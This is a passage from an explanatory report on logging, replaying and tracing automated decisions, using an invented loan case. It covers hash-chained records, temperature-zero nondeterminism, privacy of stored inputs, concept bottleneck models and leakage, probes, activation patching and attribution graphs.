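In a toy version, *H*(*a*, *b*) is the remainder when 7*a* + *b* is divided by 97, the chain starts at 5, and the numbers 310, 673, 30 (the limit in percent) and 1 (signed) stand for the four loan records.

| | Original records | Record 1 changed to 3,100 |
|---|---|---|
| *h*(1) | 54 | 31 |
| *h*(2) | 81 | 17 |
| *h*(3) | 15 | 52 |
| *h*(4) | 9 | 74 |

Changing the first record changes every later hash. An auditor who holds the original 9 can recompute the chain, get 74, and know that someone has altered a record. The toy function is easy to defeat, since an income of 407 also gives 54. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make finding such a substitute infeasible.

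The proof works only if someone outside the bank has a copy of the last hash. Otherwise the employee can change the 310, recompute all four hashes and present the new chain as the original. The bank could send its latest hash to an auditor every evening. It could also print the hash on the refusal letter, which would give the applicant a way to prove a later change without having to understand the hash.

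A hash chain cannot establish fidelity, one of the four properties of a good record, because it doesn't show whether a record was true when the bank wrote it. If faulty logging code had written 3,100 in record 1 from the start, the chain would have run 31, 17, 52, 74 and passed every check.

An intact chain also doesn't show that the record is complete. Suppose the document reader ran twice, returning 3,100 the first time and 310 the second, and the bank recorded only the second run. The four records would still form an intact chain. Someone could also remove record 4, leaving a chain that stops at 15 and looks like that of an application waiting for a signature. The auditor would notice only if they knew the later hash or the number of records. A count from another source can reveal some omissions. For example, if the bank posted 2,000 letters but has only 1,997 traces, three traces are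 missing.

A 1999 design by Schneier and Kelsey adds secret keys that change as the log grows. According to Solozobov, an intruder who takes over the system cannot alter earlier entries without detection, but can delete entries or add false ones from then on.

Sealing the records also makes it harder to add what the bank finds out later. If the bank learns after a year that a borrower has repaid, it can't add this to the original record without breaking the chain. The Decision Event Schema puts such information in a new record that points to the old one.

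### Replaying a recorded run

Two of the loan's four stages are easy to replay. Anyone with the weights in record 2 and a calculator will get 0.673 again, and the threshold rule will again produce a refusal. The bank can rerun the document reader if it kept the old version. Exact replay of a language model often fails even when the bank has saved everything in the record.

The model may no longer be available to run. A bank that runs a model on its own computers can archive a copy. If it rents the model from a supplier, the supplier decides how long each version stays available. Once a version is withdrawn, the trace still contains its dated name, but nobody outside the supplier can run it.

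Outside data change too. An agent that checked a bank balance in March will find a different one in June. Saving the result of each lookup and giving it to the agent during the replay solves this. It also prevents the replay from repeating an action, such as posting a second refusal letter.

Language models also choose words with some randomness. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove it, because the model then always picks the most probable next token. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines tested whether this makes a model repeatable. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

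All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". More differences appeared later.

The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can matter:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small next to 10²⁰. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions for each token. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how its software divides up the additions, which can change the totals very slightly. That usually makes no difference, but if two candidates for the next token are almost equally probable, a tiny change decides which one is chosen, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. The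 answer a customer gets therefore depends partly on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and the customer's bank can't record that number.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the normal software, though the company had not put much effort into making it fast.

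The company notes that a calculation that is repeatable on one machine may still give a different value on another processor or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measures when outputs diverge across hardware, software and levels of numerical precision. It proposes storing a model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but doing all the calculations in 32 bits to reduce rounding error. Both remedies have to be applied by whoever runs the server, so a bank that rents its model can only ask the supplier to apply them.

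How much this matters depends on the stage. If the recorded answer about Feynman had been the most common one, a replay would have matched it word for word about 8% of the time. Those answers were 1,000 tokens long and identical for the first 102. Small differences have far less room to build up when a document reader outputs only "310". They can grow in an agent, because a slightly different search query may return different documents, and the next step starts from those.

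The bank can still replay most of a pipeline exactly if it inserts the model's recorded answers, treating them like outside data. Everything around the model, such as the rules, the calculations and the choice of documents, then runs as before. Similarly, ContextPipe assembles a byte-for-byte identical request from the same saved snapshots, although the model may answer it differently.

Repeated runs test the model better than a single replay. If the old reader misreads the payslip in 30 of 100 new runs, the bank has a recurring fault that has probably affected other applicants. If it makes no errors in 100 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which would produce many wrong incomes across thousands of payslips a month.

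### Storage and delay

The bank with 2,000 applications a day and 40 steps in each would produce 80,000 stage records a day. With Solozobov's estimated sizes, they would take up the following space:

| Level of detail | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 16 to 40 megabytes | 6 to 15 gigabytes |
| Sampled | 160 to 400 megabytes | 58 to 146 gigabytes |
| Full | 0.4 to 1.6 gigabytes | 146 to 584 gigabytes |

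Even the full records for a year would fit on one ordinary disk. Scans of the payslips would add about as much again, since 2,000 a day at half a megabyte each come to a gigabyte a day.

Agents can need more storage, because each request to the model repeats most of the previous one. Xu and colleagues tested ContextPipe on three programming tasks. With the plain method, which adds each new message to the end, an average run sent the model about 1.05 million tokens in 30 calls, of which only about 47,000 were new to the server's cache. At roughly four bytes a token, saving every request in full takes about 4.2 megabytes per run, while saving only the new text takes about 0.2 megabytes. At 2,000 runs a day, full requests take 8.4 gigabytes and new text takes 0.4. A loan decision should need far less text than a programming task, so both figures are probably too high for the bank.

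Storage requirements are different for a service that makes many small decisions. X's recommender considers about 1,700 posts for each timeline. Keeping even the smallest lightweight record for every post would take 340 kilobytes per timeline, or 340 gigabytes for a million timelines, and hardly anyone will ever dispute the choices recorded.

Making the records tamper-evident also takes time. Solozobov collected published speeds for five methods and estimated how they would perform on full records, which are much larger than the entries in most of the original tests.

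| Method | Published speed, entries per second | Estimate for full records |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, one worker | 130 | 3 to 13 |
| Merkle tree (hashes combined in pairs) | 12,000 in bursts | 300 to 1,000 |
| Hash tree ordered by time | 700,000 | 15,000 to 70,000 |
| Blockchain shared by approved members | 3,000 to 3,500 | 100 to 300 |
| Protected area of a processor | over 1 million | 20,000 to 100,000 |

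The figures in the right-hand column are extrapolations, and nobody has measured the schema itself at these speeds. Solozobov considers the hash-chain figure too pessimistic because that test already used fairly large entries.

If the bank's 80,000 records arrive over an eight-hour day, it has to seal an average of 2.8 a second. That is close to the lowest estimate of what a single hash chain can handle, so a busy hour could cause a queue. The bank could avoid this by keeping a separate chain for each application. In the system the hash-chain figure comes from, checking and recording an action took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. Forty steps would add about 90 milliseconds to an application that then waits a quarter of an hour for a loan officer. The overhead is therefore a weak objection to recording loans in full, though Solozobov considers full records infeasible above roughly 100,000 decisions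 a second, even with the fastest methods.

### Privacy of the stored inputs

A useful trace of a loan decision contains the applicant's payslip, income and payment history, so the bank stores several more copies of her private data. The GDPR requires organizations to keep no more personal data than they need and gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions, such as when a law requires the bank to keep the data for a certain period, but the bank will eventually have to delete a record from a chain designed to reveal deletions.

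The bank can store each record in an ordinary database and put only the record's hash in the chain. It can then erase the record, and the chain will still pass its checks because the hash remains. Alternatively, the bank can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased. The encrypted data remain, but nobody can read them. Solozobov describes both methods, as well as replacing employees' names with pseudonyms.

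The Decision Event Schema goes further and recommends storing personal inputs only as hashes from the start. This would be a poor choice for the loan. The bank could confirm that the scoring model had received the same income the reader produced, but nobody could see from the record that it was 310. The hash would not keep the income secret either, because there are only about 10,000 whole-euro incomes below 10,000 euros a month, and a computer can hash them all in an instant and find the match. Appending a long random number to each income before hashing it prevents this, provided the bank stores that number separately and deletes it along with the data. Solozobov recommends encrypting, rather than hashing, values that an investigator may have to read.

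The bank also has to decide who may read what. An engineer investigating why the document reader is slow needs only times and error messages, while the complaints officer needs the payslip. Keeping the contents in separate storage, as OpenTelemetry recommends, allows different permissions for each. Limiting access matters even more if the bank sends its traces to an outside monitoring company. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, describes a setting in that gateway that removes inputs and outputs from traces before they are sent but keeps the times, token counts and model names.

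The Decision Event Schema also has a field for how long a person, such as a loan officer, took to override a result. A very short time may suggest that the officer hardly looked at the case. A manager can also use this field to rank employees by speed, which could discourage the careful checks it is meant to reveal.

Finally, the applicant can ask for a copy of her data, so the bank must be able to find every record about her, including those held in separate storage or by suppliers. It can't simply send her the whole trace. If an employee had attached another customer's payslip to her application, the record that explains her refusal would include that customer's salary. The bank would have to black out the other customer's details and still tell her that the payslip was not hers.

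## Systems built so that their intermediate results can be read

Logging can save only the results that a system produces, and a single network that turns a payslip straight into a decision may never produce an income figure. Designers can avoid this by making the system produce intermediate results that a person can read, and by making the later stages work only from those results.

### MYCIN's chain of rules

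In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It contained about 600 rules based on experts' knowledge. One rule, in a simplified textbook version, applies when a patient with serious burns has gram-negative, rod-shaped bacteria in the blood. It counts these facts as weak evidence, 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, that the bacteria are *Pseudomonas*.

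The program worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test for *Pseudomonas*, it searched for rules with that conclusion, then for the facts those rules required, and it prompted the doctor for any fact it couldn't derive. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, it combined them as *x* + *y* − *xy*, so 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.7.

A doctor could ask MYCIN why it requested a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules involved. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) notes that early systems of this kind could trace their inference steps. The trace was faithful by design, because the program displayed the rules it had applied.

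In an evaluation published in 1979, specialists gave MYCIN's treatments an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. But hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was a stand-alone program and its rules took a lot of effort to maintain. Such rules are also hard to write for images, because a specialist who recognizes fluid in an eye scan can't easily say which combinations of pixels show it.

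### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

Neural networks can learn to recognize the fluid from examples, and a designer can still make them produce a readable intermediate result. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues did this for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina, in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). The team came mainly from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

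De Fauw and colleagues' first network turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and flaws in the image. They trained it on 877 scans. To save work, people outlined the tissues in only about three of the 128 slices in each scan. The second network receives only the map, not the scan. It estimates the probability of various diagnoses, and the most urgent diagnosis determines which of four referrals the system recommends: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. They trained this network on the maps of 14,884 scans for which they knew the right referral.

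They tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to determine the right referral. The system was wrong in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they, like the system, saw only the scan. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go directly from the scan to the referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so using the readable map did not measurably reduce accuracy. The map also lets a doctor who disagrees with a referral see whether the disagreement is about what is in the eye or about what to do next.

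The map was even more useful when the team tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate rose to 46.6%, and the team could see the cause in the maps, where the first network had marked unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of the retina. The system runs five copies of this network, and their maps of the new scans differed strongly, which could serve as a warning. The team had people outline tissues in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the first network.

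| Scanner | Wrong referrals at first | Outlined scans added | Wrong referrals after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 5.5% of 997 patients | | |
| Second type | 46.6% of 116 patients | 152 | 3.4% |
| Third type | 16.4% in a set of 61 scans | 6 | 9.8% |

The second network needed no retraining, so nobody had to collect thousands of scans with known referrals from the new machine. The 3.4% is four errors in 116 patients, too few to show that the system did better on the new machine than on the old one.

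The map also limits the system, because each point gets a single label and anything the 15 classes don't cover is lost before the second network starts. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that a richer map could help with conditions such as glaucoma.

### What followed in eye care

The system did less well outside the hospital. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on scans from high-street optometrists in the UK. The system could process the scans of only 204 of 396 participants, so the others had no map to read. A longer report on the trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), explains that the system supported two manufacturers' scanners and that 30% of the images from those had an unsuitable size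 or format. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Use of telemedicine and artificial intelligence* (2020), shows that the organizers first planned to admit only patients scanned on two particular devices, but dropped this condition in November 2021.

Where the system did run, it recommended a referral for 96% of the patients who needed one, but also for 80% of those who didn't. The second figure is imprecise because the study included few such patients. Sharma and colleagues then compared the system's recommendations with its own preset referral rules instead of clinicians' decisions. By that standard, every referral it recommended was correct. Its sensitivity in diagnosing retinal disease also rose, from 68.1% to 82.6%.

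Sharma and colleagues attribute the system's weak results partly to these fixed rules, since the clinicians also considered patients' histories and preferences. They made the comparison only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that much of the over-referral came from the rule that turns a diagnosis into a referral. A hospital could change that rule without retraining either network.

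Other researchers have kept the two-stage design. *iERM* describes a system that first maps the tissue and then grades the severity of a membrane on the retina. The system did better than a one-stage classifier on its developers' own data and on two outside datasets. In *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, Lux, Berger and colleagues (2025) use a graph of blood vessels and the areas between them as the readable stage. They chose a detailed graph because diagnosis from a few known biomarkers often loses much of the information in the image.

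A system's readable results may play no part in its decision. The model in *GlaucomaMarker* (2026) selects from 48 fixed sentences to report a diagnosis and several findings about an eye. It chooses the diagnosis by comparing the image with two of those sentences and doesn't use the findings, so a doctor could correct every finding without changing the diagnosis.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a general method for building a readable stage into a neural network. The designer picks a list of concepts that experts already use, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray, and resizes one layer of the network to have one unit for each concept. Training then pushes each unit to match its concept. The decision is

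*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

where *g* turns the input *x* into concept values and *f* turns those values into the decision. Because *f* doesn't see *x*, everything it uses has to pass through the concept layer, the bottleneck.

Training requires examples labelled with both the true concepts *c* and the right decision *y*. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from the input, and *f* learns to predict the decision from the true concepts.
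- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the values that *g* predicts, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimizing (error in the decision) + *λ* × (error in the concepts).

The larger the number *λ*, the more strongly training penalizes inaccurate concept values. When *λ* is small, the network can distort these values if that improves the decision. When *λ* is zero, it is an ordinary network, and nothing in its training makes its intermediate values match the concepts.

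Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, and on bird photographs, where it distinguishes 200 species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

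Adding the readable stage did not reduce accuracy in grading knees, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy in identifying birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. However, the bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network when the researchers changed the kind of background behind each species between training and testing. The ordinary network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%, because the ordinary network had relied more on the background.

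### Correcting a concept

An expert who sees a wrong concept value can replace it and let *f* compute the decision again. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model grades a knee with the formula

grade = 0.1 + 0.5 × (narrowing of the joint) + 0.7 × (bone spurs)

and scores both concepts from 0 to 3. For one X-ray, *g* outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, which gives a grade of 0.1 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 2.0. The radiologist sees that the supposed spurs are a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0. The grade falls to 0.6. She didn't have to argue with the grade itself, and if the hospital logs both values and her name, its engineers can later look for other X-rays with the same flaw.

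In a simulation, replacing the model's values for two of the ten knee concepts with values radiologists had recorded earlier cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Real experts, however, would sometimes make wrong corrections. The effect also depended on how the model was trained. The independent model gained the most when every concept was corrected, because its *f* had learned from true values. A joint model with *λ* = 0.01 got slightly worse after correction, because its concept values had drifted away from the concepts they were named after.

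### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose that cysts in the bone also affect the grade but aren't on the list of concepts. In joint training, *g* could learn to output 2.0 for moderate spurs without cysts and 2.2 for moderate spurs with them. A radiologist would read both values as moderate spurs, but the formula adds 0.14 to the grade for the extra 0.2. If she then sets the spur value to 0, she unknowingly deletes the information about the cysts too.

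This is a serious problem for tracing, because a log that recorded "bone spurs: 2.2" would show the correct number but mislead readers about what it meant. In a loan model, a value called "steady income" could similarly carry information about the applicant's neighbourhood, even if the bank had deliberately left neighbourhood off the list.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. A concept leaks information about the decision if

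*I*(predicted concept; decision) > *I*(true concept; decision)

A predicted concept can also leak information about another concept, if it reveals more about that concept than the true value would.

A model can predict concepts accurately and still have leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. The paper tests for leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predicted values must contain extra information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues estimate this information directly in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data.

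*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the decision, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of this leakage. A competing model that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly because its last stage predicted the answer from small differences in the concept values.

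However, a low leakage score doesn't prove that a decision is readable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on a scale where zero means no leakage about the decision. Three scored between 0.052 and 0.108, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the decision from the image rather than from the concepts, so its concepts are unlikely to carry hidden information.

### Remedies and their cost

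The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to yes or no, so that *f* can't use a difference between 2.0 and 2.2. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc limit on the information passed on, and discusses the more general principle of training a concept value to retain only information about its concept. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, because a spur to which *g* gives a 55% probability likely becomes a yes. Another remedy is independent training, in which *f* learns from true concepts and so never learns to read a hidden code.

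These remedies work poorly when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra units that had no names or labels identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the 22 named concepts almost equally well.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that some leakage is useful, provided that experts can still correct the concepts. In models with many unnamed units, corrections often have no effect on the decision. To prevent this, training also penalizes wrong decisions made after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones. This trains *f* to take the named concepts from their own units and use the unnamed units for the rest. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved the 500-unit model's decisions. The five units this model weighted most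 heavily for each species also included, on average, 4.3 of the five that the independent model weighted most.

That is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't make the decision traceable. 500 smaller influences can add up, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a less accurate model is a poor alternative. This is reasonable for identifying birds. A bank that has to show why it refused a loan may prefer the less accurate model or, better, look for the missing concepts and add them. Keeping the unnamed units separate at least shows which part of the record can't be read, whereas leakage inside the concept "bone spurs" is invisible.

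### When a readable design is feasible

The knee and eye systems lost no accuracy because medicine already had suitable intermediate results. Radiologists grade arthritis by spurs and narrowing, and eye specialists look for fluid and damaged layers. Lending is similar, since income and missed payments are named factors that a clerk can check. A readable design is much harder where experts can't say what they look for, or where nobody will pay for the labels. Language models can now suggest and label concepts. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, and that the method doesn't suit highly specialized tasks.

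Large models trained in advance for many uses also cost less to adapt because they need fewer labelled images. RETFound, which learned from more than 700,000 OCT images, performs well after further training on as few as 100 labelled ones, according to *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*. De Fauw and colleagues needed 877 outlined scans for their first stage alone. But RETFound outputs a single classification for each image, without first producing a tissue map. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* notes that users interpret it largely through after-the-fact methods such as saliency maps.

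A firm that rents a general-purpose language model cannot choose the model's internal design. The supplier trained it without the firm's task in mind, so no layer corresponds to a list of the firm's concepts, and finding readable steps inside the model requires other methods.

The firm can still put a bottleneck between two uses of the model. The bank, for example, could ask the model to fill in a short form with the income, employer and date from the payslip, and then pass only the form to the scoring stage. The form would be a true intermediate result, and correcting the income on it would change the score. This no longer holds if the scoring stage is another call to the language model and also receives the payslip, because the model could then use either the 310 on the form or the 3,100 on the payslip, and the form wouldn't show which.

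## Steps inside a single model: activations and written reasoning

If a bank lets one language model decide on loans, it may have only one stage to log, with the application as input and the decision as result. But the model passes the text through dozens of layers in a fixed order. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of earlier layers, so it fits the formal definition of a stage. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. An investigator can therefore look for the missing steps in the activations or in the written reasoning. The activations are exactly what the model used, but they are unlabeled, which makes them harder to read than the written reasoning. However, the written reasoning may not accurately describe what the model did.

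### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read one fact from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has the same form as the scoring model in the invented loan:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer for one token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The term *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the model represents a salary as monthly or yearly. She runs the model on a few thousand payslips of known type, saves *h* each time, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for monthly salaries and close to 0 for yearly ones. With activations of 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0, weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and *b* = −1.0, the sum is 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.4 − 1.0 = 0.8, so *p* = 0.69. This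 example uses three activations, but a large model has thousands per token in each layer.

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. It also shows only that the information is present in the model's activations, not whether the model uses it. For example, the activations may well encode that a payslip is in French without this affecting the loan decision.

A probe can also miss information that the activations contain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, partway through their written reasoning to predict which of four answers each would eventually give. Linear probes, which use one token's activations at a time, did little better than chance. A probe that weighs and combines the activations of all the tokens so far worked well, and in DeepSeek-R1 it could predict the answer from the second half of the layers.

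### Replacing an activation

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, an engineer can rerun the same case, replace the activations that carry that information, and let the remaining layers run. This technique is called activation patching. Suppose the model approved an application that listed a monthly salary of 3,100 euros. If the engineer puts in the activations from a yearly salary of 3,100 euros and the approval turns into a refusal, the model was using the difference between monthly and yearly.

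Researchers use many such replacements to find a circuit, the small part of a network responsible for one behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for this work, explains that testing every connection separately takes a lot of computation, so some methods estimate all the effects from a single forward and backward pass through the network. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. The replacements can be zeros, average values or values from another input, and the choice can change which of two methods looks better.

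The check can also give the worse of two circuits the better score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found this in some pairs when it compared circuits of equal size from four automatic methods. For one of the methods, with zeros as the replacement, choosing the better-scoring circuit in such pairs lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average covers only the pairs the score ranked wrongly, so the typical loss would be smaller.

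### Attribution graphs

Probes and patches both start from a guess about what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that maps a model's steps without such a guess. The main obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process information within each token. The transcoder uses units called features, few of which are active at once. The one built for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers name a feature by reading texts that activate it.

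For a given prompt, a program then draws a graph of how the active features affected one another and the next token. The strength of the arrow from a feature *s* to a feature *t* is

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activity of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection for this prompt. The input to *t* is the sum of all the arrows that lead to it. If one feature has activity 2 and weight 1.5, and another has activity 1 and weight −0.5, then *t* receives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the program removes the parts with little influence on the output. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes.

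The graph describes the transcoder, which is an imperfect copy of the parts of the model it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced those parts in a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the model had found easy to predict. For each graph they therefore add the remaining differences back in as "error nodes". The total then matches the original exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that this is because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder missed. The error nodes don't show how the model computed the missing part.

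### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorized the whole phrase or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for the word "capital", activated features that make the model output "Austin". The graph also had a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

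Because the graph describes a copy, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time.

| Suppressed features | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas weakens; "say a capital" barely changes | Capitals of other states |
| The word "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens; Texas barely changes | "Austin" becomes less likely |
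| "Say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained Dallas, so the answer must have depended on the state that the model represented internally. The swaps that needed a stronger intervention involved places that are not US states.

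"Texas" is an intermediate result, much like the 310 on the applicant's record. It appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, later steps use it, and changing it changes the result. But a program recorded the 310, whereas people had to find the Texas features, group them and name them. Because of the shortcut, the Texas step also accounts for only part of the answer.

In another example, closer to a real decision, Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. Its answer was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. In a different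 case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the answer was chest pain. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

### Coverage, cost and fidelity of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model did.

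One large gap was attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. The graphs showed what information had moved but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. The graph for a loan model that picks "approve" or "refuse" from a list in its instructions could be equally unhelpful. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds the missing attention steps and uses them to confirm several hypotheses that could not be tested with the first graphs, though it leaves many questions about attention open.

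Most of the work comes at the start, because each model needs its own transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training transcoders at scale. Once the transcoder is trained, drawing a graph is fairly quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used transcoders for individual layers, reports times from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. But each graph explains only one token. At one to two minutes per graph, covering every token of a 500-token answer would take between 8 and 17 hours. It would make more sense to wait for a complaint and then graph one important token, such as "refuse", as long as the same model is still available. Reading the graph also takes a person considerable time.

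Researchers have raised more serious doubts about fidelity. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) trained transcoders on a toy network whose real steps were known. The transcoders sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct connections that gave the same result. Training encourages this by penalizing active features. In the Dallas case, for example, a single Dallas feature that leads straight to "Austin" could incur a smaller penalty than separate Dallas and Texas features. The Dallas result is fairly safe from this objection, because the original model answered "Sacramento" after the swap. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is less certain and could partly be an artefact. Preliminary evidence from real language models also suggests that two kinds of transcoder can produce very different steps for the same behaviour.

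Ameisen and colleagues had already found that when they disturbed their copy and the original model in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism researchers already understood. It found interesting structure there too, but also hints that the transcoder breaks a computation down differently from the model. Circuits found without transcoders can also be incomplete. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an earlier study by Marks and colleagues (2025) interpreted circuits with a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would mean the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour.

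The method has spread beyond text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it to trace features in an image generator. It is less clear whether such tools help investigators in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and observing what the model did. Explanations written with interpretability tools were no better than those based on the transcript alone. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on.

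For now, an attribution graph is best treated as a hypothesis that an expert can test on the original model. It is too incomplete to serve as a routine record of a decision's stages. A bank that rents its model can't draw one, because the supplier doesn't give the bank the model's activations.

### Why written reasoning looks like a stage record

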